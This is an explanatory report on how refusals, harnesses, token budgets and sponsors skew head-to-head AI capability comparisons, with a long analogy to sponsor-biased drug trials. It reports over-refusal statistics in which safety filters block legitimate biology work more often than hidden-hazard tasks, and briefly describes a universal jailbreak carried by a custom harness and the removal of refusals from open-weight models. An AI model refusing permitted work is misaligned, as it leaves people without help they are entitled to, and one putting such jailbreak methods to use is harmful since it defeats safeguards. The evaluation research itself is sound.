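# How the choice of comparator biases AI capability comparisons used in policy

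## What a head-to-head comparison measures

A head-to-head comparison scores two or more AI models on the same capability, so that a reader can rank them or call them equal. Governments and AI companies rely on such comparisons for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or planning work with a pathogen. The comparator is the model against which the others are measured.

Policymakers mostly use these tests to support one of three claims. The first is parity, meaning that one model matches another. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, so a finding of parity bears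 on whether restricting the American model still achieves anything. The second claim is that one model trails another by some number of months, known as the capability lag. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier, and officials can read such a figure as the time defenders have left to prepare.

The remaining claim is that a model adds no risk beyond what other models already allow. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines it relative to the tools an actor already has. When a US directive cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do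 what had worried the government. European rules formally apply the same idea by exempting a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" from a duty to publish safety summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The parts of a test

In an example task, a tester gives an AI system the source code of a web server and asks for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in the server to break into it.

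The model is the trained network, for instance Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. On its own, it can only write an exploit as text. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and repeated turns. With a suitable harness, the model can start the server, run the exploit against it, read the crash report and try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial harnesses for programming.

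Two things can stop the exploit from appearing. In a model-level refusal, the model declines the request because its developer trained it to. A system-level safeguard is separate from the model, such as a classifier that recognises a request for an exploit and blocks it before the model replies. A developer can switch the classifier off for trusted testers, but removing the model's refusal behaviour takes further training. Many reports don't distinguish between them clearly. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, use "refusal" for both, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biology agents, counts them separately. Separate counts are more useful because a tester with the developer's help can remove one and still face the other.

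Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. For the web server, that could mean rewording the request, adding a debugger or allowing ten attempts. Even small changes can affect scores. When CAISI ran its mathematics tests without a prompt format that GLM-5.2's developer recommends, scores were 5–10% lower.

The last factor is the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write before the test stops it. If the budget runs out while the model is still debugging its exploit, the attempt counts as a failure. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

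### Three questions, three configurations

Different tests are needed to measure the most a model can do, what the released product will do for an ordinary user, and what a determined attacker could get out of it. Readers often take one score as the answer to all three questions.

| Question | Safeguards | Harness and budget | How to treat a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most the model can do | System-level filters off; ideally a version without trained refusals | The best setup for that model, with a budget large enough for the score to level off | As missing data |
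| What an ordinary user gets | Exactly as released | The product's own, at normal settings | As a real result |
| What an attacker could get | As released, but under attack; for an open-weight model, assume removal | Whatever the attacker could build for a stated sum | As an obstacle to work around |

For its capability tests, CAISI had system-level safeguards disabled on the leading American models to find the most they could do. It left every model's trained refusals in place, so even those scores may understate the models' capability. A limited budget can also make scores too low. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends calling a score a lower bound if it still rises with extra budget.

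A comparison of what ordinary users receive should leave the filters on and score a refusal as zero, because the user gets no help with that task. CAISI turned the filters back on when it tested safeguards, to match what the public gets.

Testing what an attacker can get from a model is harder because attackers also do elicitation. OpenAI describes how AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an attack pattern that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The experts then used Codex to build a custom harness that carried the pattern from turn to turn. A test with a few crude prompts would have missed this jailbreak. With an open-weight model, an attacker can skip the jailbreak and edit the refusals out of a downloaded copy, so the most an attacker can get from the model is close to the most it can do.

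Bowen and colleagues show why a decision needs more than one of these answers. Suppose a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably. Its developer might safely offer it through a monitored online service but should not publish the weights. Testing only the released version would make this model look safe in any form. A second model, with weak refusals and no dangerous abilities, presents little danger now, but the same safeguards would be a serious problem in a more capable successor. Testing only raw ability would miss that weakness.

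A fair comparison therefore needs both scores to come from the same row of the table. Testers can usually reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which includes filters, but they run an open-weight model on their own machines with no outside filter. Without special access, they end up comparing one company's product with another company's bare model.

### The arithmetic of a score

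When testers count refusals as failures, the observed score follows a simple formula:

$$S = (1 - r) \times p$$

Here $r$ is the share of tasks the model refuses and $p$ is its solve rate on the rest, under the given harness and token budget. In an invented test of 100 tasks, Model A refuses 40 and solves 48 of the other 60, while Model B refuses none and solves 48.

| | Share refused | Solve rate on attempted tasks | Observed score |
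|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Model B | 0% | 48% | 48% |

A and B tie, with each completing 48 tasks in 100. The tie accurately reflects what an ordinary user gets from either product, but it badly misrepresents their ability, because A solves 80% of the tasks it attempts and B solves 48%.

Calling A an "80% model" assumes that refusals are unrelated to difficulty, so that A would have solved the 40 refused tasks at the same rate as the other 60. If the refused tasks were harder and A could have solved only half of them, its real ability is 68%. Without an assumption about the refused tasks, A's ability could be anywhere from 48%, if it would have failed them all, to 88%, if it would have solved them all.

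There is reason to doubt that refusals are random. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and those may well be the advanced ones. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the gap in refusal rates between routine research and mock threats widened as the biosafety level of the task rose, which random refusal would not produce. When a model refuses nearly every run, counting only the runs it didn't refuse is nearly useless as a correction. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports a 9.4% success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking challenges, where it refused 106 of 117 runs. The model therefore succeeded on all 11 of the other runs, but 11 runs are not enough to infer that it can solve every challenge.

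Testers also disagree about whether to count refusals as failures. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of skill at breaking into systems, reruns refused tasks and keeps the refusals out of the capability score. A would beat B by 80% to 48% under a rule that drops refused tasks without rerunning them, with no change in either model's behaviour.

### How a harness reverses a ranking

The score depends on the solve rate $p$ as well as on refusals, and $p$ depends partly on the harness. Suppose that neither invented model refuses anything, and that A can solve 80% of the tasks in a good harness. If A is tested in a harness that halves its solve rate to 40%, while B stays at 48%, then B leads by eight percentage points even though it is the weaker model.

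In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 57.14% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 49.21%. In the PI harness, Claude's score nearly halved to 30.16% while GPT's rose to 60.32%, so Claude went from about 8 points ahead to about 30 points behind.

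Both models used the same harness each time, so a shared harness does not guarantee a fair test. Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to how each harness handles errors. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can leave the model waiting with no sign that anything is wrong. GPT set its own time limits on most commands and did well in PI. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical mistakes. It cut off Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 48 times across the study's three benchmarks because the model kept sending the same malformed edit.

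The reversal itself may be due to chance. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks out of 63, with one scored run per task, and a rerun might erase it. The 38-point swing in the gap is much harder to attribute to luck. However, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 research and development tasks in three harness settings, and the order never changed. A reversal is therefore possible but not certain, and testers have to check for it.

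The risk grows when each model runs in a different harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A rival that scored 50% would beat the first figure but not the second. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the harness moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points on a test of general assistant tasks, though the harnesses also differed somewhat in their tools. Starace concludes that when one team tests model A in its best harness and another tests model B in its own, nobody can separate the models' effects from the harnesses'.

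NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends scoring every model identically but allows prompts and settings to vary when the goal is to find out what a model can do. OpenAI accepts either a shared harness or a small set of standard ones chosen in advance, and asks for a clear label when each model gets its own optimised setup. It also suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for programming tests. Using Codex may not favour OpenAI, since it never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score in Li and colleagues' results.

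### Which way the error points

A handicap on one model shifts the result of a comparison in a predictable direction, and that direction determines what kind of policy mistake follows.

In the earlier example of a 48–48 tie, A could be a new model awaiting release and B a model that has been public for a year. A is far more capable than B, but its refusals lowered its score. A regulator could take the tie to mean that A adds nothing to what people can already do, and approve it. The danger would then appear once someone got past the refusals.

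If B is instead the new model, perhaps an open-weight one, and A is the established leader, the same two scores suggest that B has caught up when it is really well behind. A government might respond with emergency restrictions or decide that its chip controls have failed. The handicap on A, now the comparator, makes the new model look alarming. It also shrinks the estimated lag in months.

A handicap that applies equally to both models still distorts the result. If A and B each refused half of the tasks at random, their scores would fall from 80% and 48% to 40% and 24%, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 16. A tight token budget can have a similar effect. AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so giving every model the same small budget lowers the newest model's score the most. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time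 with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold for dangerous capability.

A comparison can handicap one model without anyone acting in bad faith, but its sponsor, the party that pays for or runs it, often benefits from a particular result. A company seeking approval for a release benefits if its own model underperforms on a danger test. When the same company advertises to customers, it benefits if the rival model underperforms, much as a drug maker benefits when a trial gives the competing drug at too low a dose. Readers can't detect either handicap from the two scores alone. They also need each model's refusal count, safeguard settings, harness and token budget.

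## Drug trials: how dose, rival drug and sponsor decide the winner

Drug companies have paid for head-to-head trials of their own drugs for decades, and other researchers have reviewed the published trials to see which drug won and who paid. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviews trials of second-generation antipsychotics, which largely replaced older schizophrenia drugs such as haloperidol. No consistent ranking allows all three of the wins in the title, so something besides the drugs must have decided some of the results.

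Heres and colleagues found 42 reports of randomised trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with each other, 33 of them with company funding. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drug names and doses masked and without knowing who had paid, and judged which drug came out ahead. They agreed every time, and the sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 trials (90%). The share was the same among the peer-reviewed abstracts (19 of 21). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

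An abstract is the investigators' own summary, so favourable wording could account for part of the 90%. Two members of the team therefore also read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsor, to look for choices that could have helped the sponsor's drug. They found them in the doses, the patients admitted, the statistics and the reporting. This part of the work is more speculative, because nobody had rerun a trial without the suspect choices to prove that any of them changed a result. Most of the choices looked too subtle to be deliberate attempts to mislead.

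### Too little of one drug, too much of another

Competitors' trials often gave patients too much risperidone. Evidence from the mid-1990s pointed to a best range of 4 to 8 mg a day. Above that, patients had a growing risk of movement disorders, such as tremor and stiffness, and no extra relief from psychosis. Heres and colleagues found that trials sponsored by risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, up to 12 mg in several cases, and some left out the 4 mg dose that experts later recommended. The designers of the earliest trials can hardly be blamed, because the evidence on dose was not yet available, but later designers could have adjusted.

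Other trials set doses of olanzapine and clozapine too low. Several capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others kept average clozapine doses below 400 mg a day, although 600 or even 900 mg had worked well in patients whom other drugs had failed. The low clozapine doses probably affected the results. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found that clozapine beat risperidone at doses above 400 mg a day. A trial that uses lower doses may show clozapine to be equal or inferior to a drug it would beat at its proper dose.

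Some drugs need slower dose increases than others, and even a designer with no stake in the result can't make a comparison between them perfectly fair. Doctors have to raise risperidone and clozapine in steps, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, patients on olanzapine therefore spend more of the time at a full dose. Raising the other drug faster would close that gap but would probably cause more side effects. Giving everyone a fixed dose would avoid the problem but depart from normal practice, in which doctors adjust doses to the patient.

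Which drug a dose mismatch favours depends on what the trial measures. AAFP's *Low-Dose Rofecoxib vs. High-Dose Naproxen* summarises a three-month trial of two painkillers in 5,557 people with arthritis. The investigators gave rofecoxib at 25 mg a day, its low dose for pain relief, and naproxen at 500 mg twice a day, its high dose for inflammation. Those doses would favour naproxen in a comparison of pain relief, but they favour rofecoxib in a comparison of stomach damage, because naproxen is harder on the stomach at higher doses. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, and Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, mentions a Merck trial whose stated purpose was to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen.

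Dose also complicates the claim that the newer antipsychotics improved on the old ones. Geddes and colleagues (2000) reviewed trials of newer drugs against older ones, mostly haloperidol, and found that the newer drugs' advantage in controlling symptoms disappeared when the older drug was given in moderate doses. The newer drugs still caused fewer movement disorders. The American treatment guideline that Heres and colleagues used as their standard allowed 5 to 20 mg of haloperidol a day, and they noted that the best dose was still uncertain. A sponsor could therefore choose a dose that put haloperidol at a disadvantage and still follow the guideline.

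The heartburn drug esomeprazole is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up the older drug omeprazole, and the same company sold both. Trials that compared 40 mg of esomeprazole with 20 mg of omeprazole could show that the new tablet worked better than the old one, but they couldn't separate the effect of the molecule from the effect of the doubled dose.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of 42 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, almost all of which compared unequal doses. It also cites *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon, Gurwitz and colleagues, 1994), which examined 61 articles on arthritis drugs, as evidence that companies can produce a significant result by comparing unequal doses.

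### A weak rival, or a good one badly given

A sponsor can also choose which rival drug to test against. AstraZeneca paid for every direct comparison between its statin rosuvastatin, which reached the US market in 2003, and Pfizer's atorvastatin, approved in 1996. Pfizer had earlier paid for most of the trials that compared atorvastatin with older statins. *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) reports this pattern. It notes that some companies selectively test their products against strategic competitors, and that a tendency to pick weaker competitors can skew the evidence as a whole.

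The maker of the rival drug rarely has a say in the trial. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials. In 285 of them, the control group received a different active treatment, not just another dose or form of the same drug. Of those 285 trials, 78% had a single industry sponsor, and in 47% one company owned all the treatments compared.

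Sometimes the result of a trial is almost certain in advance. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares the sponsor's drug, already known to have little effect on weight, with a drug already known to cause a lot of weight gain. The measurements may be accurate, but there is hardly any uncertainty about which treatment is better. Under medical ethics, doctors should enrol patients in a randomised trial only when that uncertainty is real.

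A strong drug can lose a trial if patients receive it in the wrong way. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (Johansen and Gøtzsche, 1999) describes this in trials on cancer patients with weakened immune systems. The trials compared the newer drug fluconazole with amphotericin B, an established treatment that doctors normally give into a vein. Many patients swallowed the amphotericin B instead, and because the gut absorbs it poorly, little reached their blood. Some investigators also reported a single combined result for patients on amphotericin B and patients on nystatin, a drug that does little in this setting.

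The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics were compared with it, so some volunteers had probably already tried it without success. Unless the investigators excluded those people, they were testing risperidone partly on patients known not to respond to it. Heres and colleagues found that trial reports seldom mentioned excluding them.

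### CATIE, a publicly funded check

Publicly funded trials can check the sponsored results. The US National Institutes of Health paid for one called CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), whose first results appeared in 2005. Its first phase compared four newer antipsychotics with perphenazine, an older and cheaper one. The main measure was how long patients took the drug before they or their doctors stopped it for any reason.

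Most patients stopped taking their assigned drug within 18 months, according to MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?*: 64% of those on olanzapine, 74% on risperidone, 75% on perphenazine, 79% on ziprasidone and 82% on quetiapine. Perphenazine's stopping rate was not significantly worse than that of any of the four newer drugs, which was awkward for companies that had presented their products as a clear advance. The psychiatrist Henry Nasrallah concluded that there were "no winners or losers".

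The figures also help resolve the circular ranking in the title of Heres and colleagues' review. Olanzapine did best of the three drugs, followed by risperidone and then quetiapine. The pooled analysis of 78 studies found the same order for symptoms, although it included many of the industry's own trials. These results support the title's claims that olanzapine beats risperidone and risperidone beats quetiapine, but not that quetiapine beats olanzapine.

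Public funding removed the sponsor's interest in CATIE's result but left open whether the doses gave every drug a fair chance. Some psychiatrists attributed olanzapine's lead to generous dosing. MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* treats the typical olanzapine dose, 20.1 mg a day, as equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone. Patients on ziprasidone typically took 112.8 mg, which is 30% less. Perphenazine patients took 20.8 mg, compared with an old community standard of 36 to 64 mg. If the critics are right, perphenazine remained competitive at little more than half of the lowest customary dose.

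The ranking of the drugs also depended on the patients. Patient Care Online reported on a later CATIE analysis of 114 people who had started on perphenazine and stopped taking it. They tended to do better on quetiapine than on risperidone, even though quetiapine was the drug that patients in the first phase had stopped taking most often. The group is small, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that one ranking holds for everyone with schizophrenia.

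CATIE's main measure counts a patient stopping a drug as a failure of that drug, even if it was controlling the symptoms and the patient stopped because of weight gain. This is sensible for a doctor deciding what to prescribe, because a drug can't help a patient who won't take it. A pharmacologist who wants to know what the drug does in people who take it would need a different analysis. Testers of AI models likewise have to decide whether to count a model's refusal to do a task as a failure.

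Trial statisticians have standard ways of handling patients who drop out. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they took the drug. One way to fill in missing scores is to carry forward each dropout's last recorded score, while an "observed cases" analysis uses only the patients who stayed. The results can differ a good deal if patients who are doing badly on one drug tend to leave. Heres and colleagues found signs that authors chose between the last two methods after seeing the results. When the carried-forward scores showed no significant difference between the drugs, a report could present the observed cases in detail as the study's outcome. Bero and colleagues found that the statin trials they studied commonly lacked an intention-to-treat analysis.

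### How often the sponsor's drug wins

Bero and colleagues studied 192 published trials that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. They defined the test drug as the newer statin, or as the statin when the rival was another kind of drug. Among the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial as when another company did, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high.

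These are ratios of odds, so they do not mean that a win was 20 times as likely. Suppose a drug wins 20% of the trials that other companies fund, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives five to one, or a win in about 83% of trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 93 for results and from about 7 to 168 for conclusions, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

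Larger surveys across many diseases find smaller differences. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. The experimental treatment got a favourable result in 83.3% of the trials with industry funding and 58.6% of those with only non-profit funding. Industry paid for 182 of the trials, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. Two companies with competing drugs funded a trial together in only three cases.

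Of 57 industry-funded trials designed only to test whether a drug was equivalent to its rival or not much worse, 55 succeeded. The design may explain this more than the funding does, since *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, a 2016 reply by Soonawala and colleagues, reported success in 83% of 175 such comparisons, with no important difference between funders.

The broadest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It drew on 75 papers about drugs and medical devices, including studies that compared a drug with a placebo. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*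 describes a more recent study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Of these, 68% had industry funding, and the sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor.

Poor technique does not explain these differences. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry-funded and other studies on the usual safeguards against bias, such as how investigators assigned patients to groups and followed them up, except that industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. Flacco and colleagues found that industry trials were also larger and more often registered in advance. A reader who checks only whether investigators ran a trial properly will therefore miss whatever is skewing the results.

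### Where the bias lies

Naci and colleagues challenged the idea that sponsors distort results at all. They defined a trial as biased only if it overestimates or underestimates a treatment's true effect. A high share of wins doesn't establish bias in this sense, because the winning drugs may really be better at the doses tested.

To find out, Naci and colleagues collected 183 statin trials, 146 with industry funding and 37 without, and combined them in a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share. If one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, the two together give an indirect estimate of A against B, which analysts can combine with any trials that compare the two directly. They treated each statin at each dose level as a separate treatment, so a trial of a high dose of one statin against a low dose of another no longer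 counted as a test of which statin was stronger. The outcome was the change in LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, measured in a laboratory.

After accounting for dose, Naci and colleagues detected no effect of sponsorship. Cholesterol fell by an average of 1.77 mg/dL more in industry trials, with a 95% credible interval from 11.12 mg/dL more to 7.66 mg/dL less. That interval is wide, and they acknowledge that the test had little power to detect bias. They put more weight on a side-by-side comparison, in which the same statin at the same dose did about equally well regardless of who funded the trial. Industry trials had covered 31 of the 35 combinations of drug and dose tested in independent trials.

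This is compatible with what Bero and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a company tests a high dose of its own statin against a low dose of a rival's and reports a larger fall in cholesterol. Bero and colleagues would count a win for the sponsor. Naci and colleagues would compare the result with what other trials had found for those two doses and see nothing wrong with it. Both would be right, but a reader would be wrong to take the trial as proof that the sponsor's drug is better. The measurements in the statin trials were sound, so the main problem seems to be which comparisons companies chose to run.

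Statins may be unusually easy to compare fairly, so the absence of bias in statin results doesn't rule it out in psychiatric trials. The relation between a statin's dose and its effect is well established, which makes mismatched doses easy to spot, and measuring cholesterol in a laboratory leaves little room for judgement. Psychiatric trials depend on interviews and rating scales, and the best doses of several antipsychotics were still uncertain when the trials ran.

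Defenders of the industry also argue that a company may simply fund the large trials it expects to win, since it has usually run many smaller ones first and has a good idea of how its drug will do. Flacco and colleagues list this as one of four possible explanations of their results, but could not tell how much each contributed. The others are that industry trials are more rigorous, that companies choose rival drugs and outcomes that secure a win, and that they leave failures unpublished. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, goes further and argues that industry influence should not count as a distinct form of bias.

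Oostrom tested this reply directly by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, funded 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funders. The choice of a strong drug or a weak rival can't explain that gap, since all the trials compared the same two drugs. Three trials are very few, but the pattern held across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she collected. A drug looked 49% more effective when its maker funded the trial than when it was tested against the same rivals without its maker's funding.

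She then looked for the cause of the sponsor's advantage. For a given pair of drugs, trials with different funders were similar in dose, length, size and the kinds of patients enrolled, and adjusting for these made little difference. Adding unpublished trials reduced the advantage, most of which arose because trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published. The advantage was also smaller among trials that investigators had registered in advance.

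These findings weaken the case that Heres and colleagues made against trial design, since many of the drugs are the same, but they don't refute it. Oostrom's data covered the dose and length of each trial, but the measures she lists do not include how quickly doctors raised the dose or whether the rival drug had already failed to help the patients. She also compared trials of the same pair of drugs, which leaves out the effect of choosing a different rival. She agrees with the critics about that choice, finding that companies do test more effective drugs and select worse ones to compare them with.

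The sponsor's degree of control also seems to matter. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But among the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated effects by 12% on average. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report preliminary results from a larger project, which suggest that commercially funded trials in general exaggerate effects by about 10%.

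Together, the studies suggest that much of the sponsor's advantage comes from choosing the rival drug and the dose before the trial, and from choosing which results to publish afterward. The same could easily happen with AI models. If a developer privately runs twenty comparisons with a competitor's model and publishes only the five it wins, a reader who counts wins will be misled even though each published result is accurate. Rerunning the five tests would not reveal the problem, because the scores would come out the same.

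### The counterparts in AI tests

Dose corresponds to elicitation and the token budget. These determine how much of a drug's or a model's strength the test brings out, and the same amount can be enough for one side but too little for the other. The route of administration corresponds to the harness. Amphotericin B taken by mouth never reaches the infection in useful quantities, and a capable model in an unsuitable harness can fail because a command hangs or the harness rejects an edit. Non-adherence corresponds to refusal, since in both cases the test records a failure without showing what the drug or the model could have done. The analogy is loose in places, particularly for refusal, which developers deliberately train into their models.

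| In a drug trial | In an AI comparison | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Elicitation and token budget | Whether each model's score had levelled off |
| Route of administration | Harness | Whether each model also ran in a harness that suits it |
| Non-adherence | Refusal | How many tasks each model refused, and how testers scored them |
| Choice of rival drug | Choice of comparator | Whether a stronger or newer rival was available |
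| Sponsor | Whoever pays for or runs the test | Who gains from the result, and which results stayed unpublished |

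## Biology tests in which refusals count as failures

AI models often refuse biology tasks, even legitimate ones. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, measured how often this happens in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which it built with American Wetware.

The test has 107 tasks for AI agents. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and contain a hidden hazard. In one, the agent must help produce an unnamed protein, and it can discover that the protein is a toxin only by analysing the attached sequence file. LatchBio ran ten models in 16 combinations of model and harness: four Claude models in both Claude Code and PI, two GPT models in both Codex and PI, and two Grok and two Gemini models in PI alone. It gave each combination every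 task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Most refusals came from filters in the provider's API, not from the model. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of Routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%. That 4% may understate how often the model would refuse without the filter, because it had no chance to refuse the blocked tasks.

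### Why legitimate work fared worse

Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, the reverse of what a safeguard should do. LatchBio attributes this to filters that react to the wording of a request. Routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while Red-Team tasks were written to avoid such terms and carried the hazard in their data. Combinations that refused more tasks of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), which is consistent with a single trigger for both.

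The test's design partly explains the result. LatchBio chose Routine tasks that often sound alarming and wrote Red-Team tasks that don't, so a filter that uses only the prompt was bound to do badly. LatchBio also doesn't claim that every Routine task is harmless, and accepts that a cautious developer might refuse some.

A test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio showed the opposite pattern. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 high-risk questions and 144 benign ones to 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the high-risk questions and about 24% of the benign ones. SecureBio varied the wording so that spotting alarming words would not be enough to identify a dangerous question, but the danger was always in the text, and there were no files to analyse. Together, the two tests suggest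 that safeguards recognise many dangerous requests from their text but miss danger in attached data.

Refusals also depend heavily on which company's service the tester uses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests they came from a shared filter rather than each model's own reasoning. The refusal share $r$ in the score formula $S = (1 - r) \times p$ may therefore reflect a company's filter settings more than anything about the model.

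### Zero, dropped or retried

*BioSecBench-Refusal* records whether an agent attempted each Routine task, not whether it succeeded, so it supplies $r$ but not the solve rate $p$. An example with invented solve rates shows why $p$ matters. Suppose the strictest Opus combination, which refused 74% of Routine tasks, solves 80% of those it attempts, while GPT-5.5, which refused 44% in total, solves 50% of those it attempts.

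| Treatment of refusals | Opus | GPT-5.5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as zero | 21% | 28% | GPT-5.5 by 7 points |
| Dropped from the count | 80% | 50% | Opus by 30 points |
| Up to three attempts, refusals random | 48% | 46% | Opus by 2 points |
| Up to three attempts, same tasks refused every time | 21% | 28% | GPT-5.5 by 7 points |

The gap between the models changes by 37 points even though neither model's abilities change. The distortion is greater in the extreme case, where the combination that refused only 7% of Routine tasks needs a solve rate of only 28% to beat the strictest Opus combination if refusals score zero, even if Opus solves every task it attempts.

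Scoring refusals as zero measures the product rather than the model's ability, as in the earlier 48–48 tie. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could therefore lower its model's score by tightening a filter, without making the model any less dangerous to someone who got past it. Tests of how well models persuade people have no common rule for refusals either, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026).

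Dropping refusals seems natural in a capability test, and LatchBio did so in a separate benchmark that grades answers. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and harness on 111 tasks that required working out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does from experimental data. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led with 50.3%. With refusals counted as failures, its score fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6, which scored 44.1% in the harness made by its developer, xAI. Opus 5 refused 17% of its runs and Grok 0.6%.

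The most serious problem with excluding refused tasks from a score is that they may be the hardest ones. On 13 tasks about how easily pathogens spread, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% in PI and 58% in Claude Code. The PI score was higher because Anthropic's filter blocked tasks there that the model attempted in Claude Code and got wrong, so those failures were not counted. When refusals were counted as failures, the model scored 38% in PI and 36% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues conclude that no standard correction will work, because the size and direction of the distortion vary from one combination to another.

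The missing tasks may also be the most dangerous. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight models on three laboratory tasks and dropped refusals from the scores. One task was to design DNA fragments that can be joined into a longer sequence:

| Model | Share refused | Score with refusals dropped | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
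| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |

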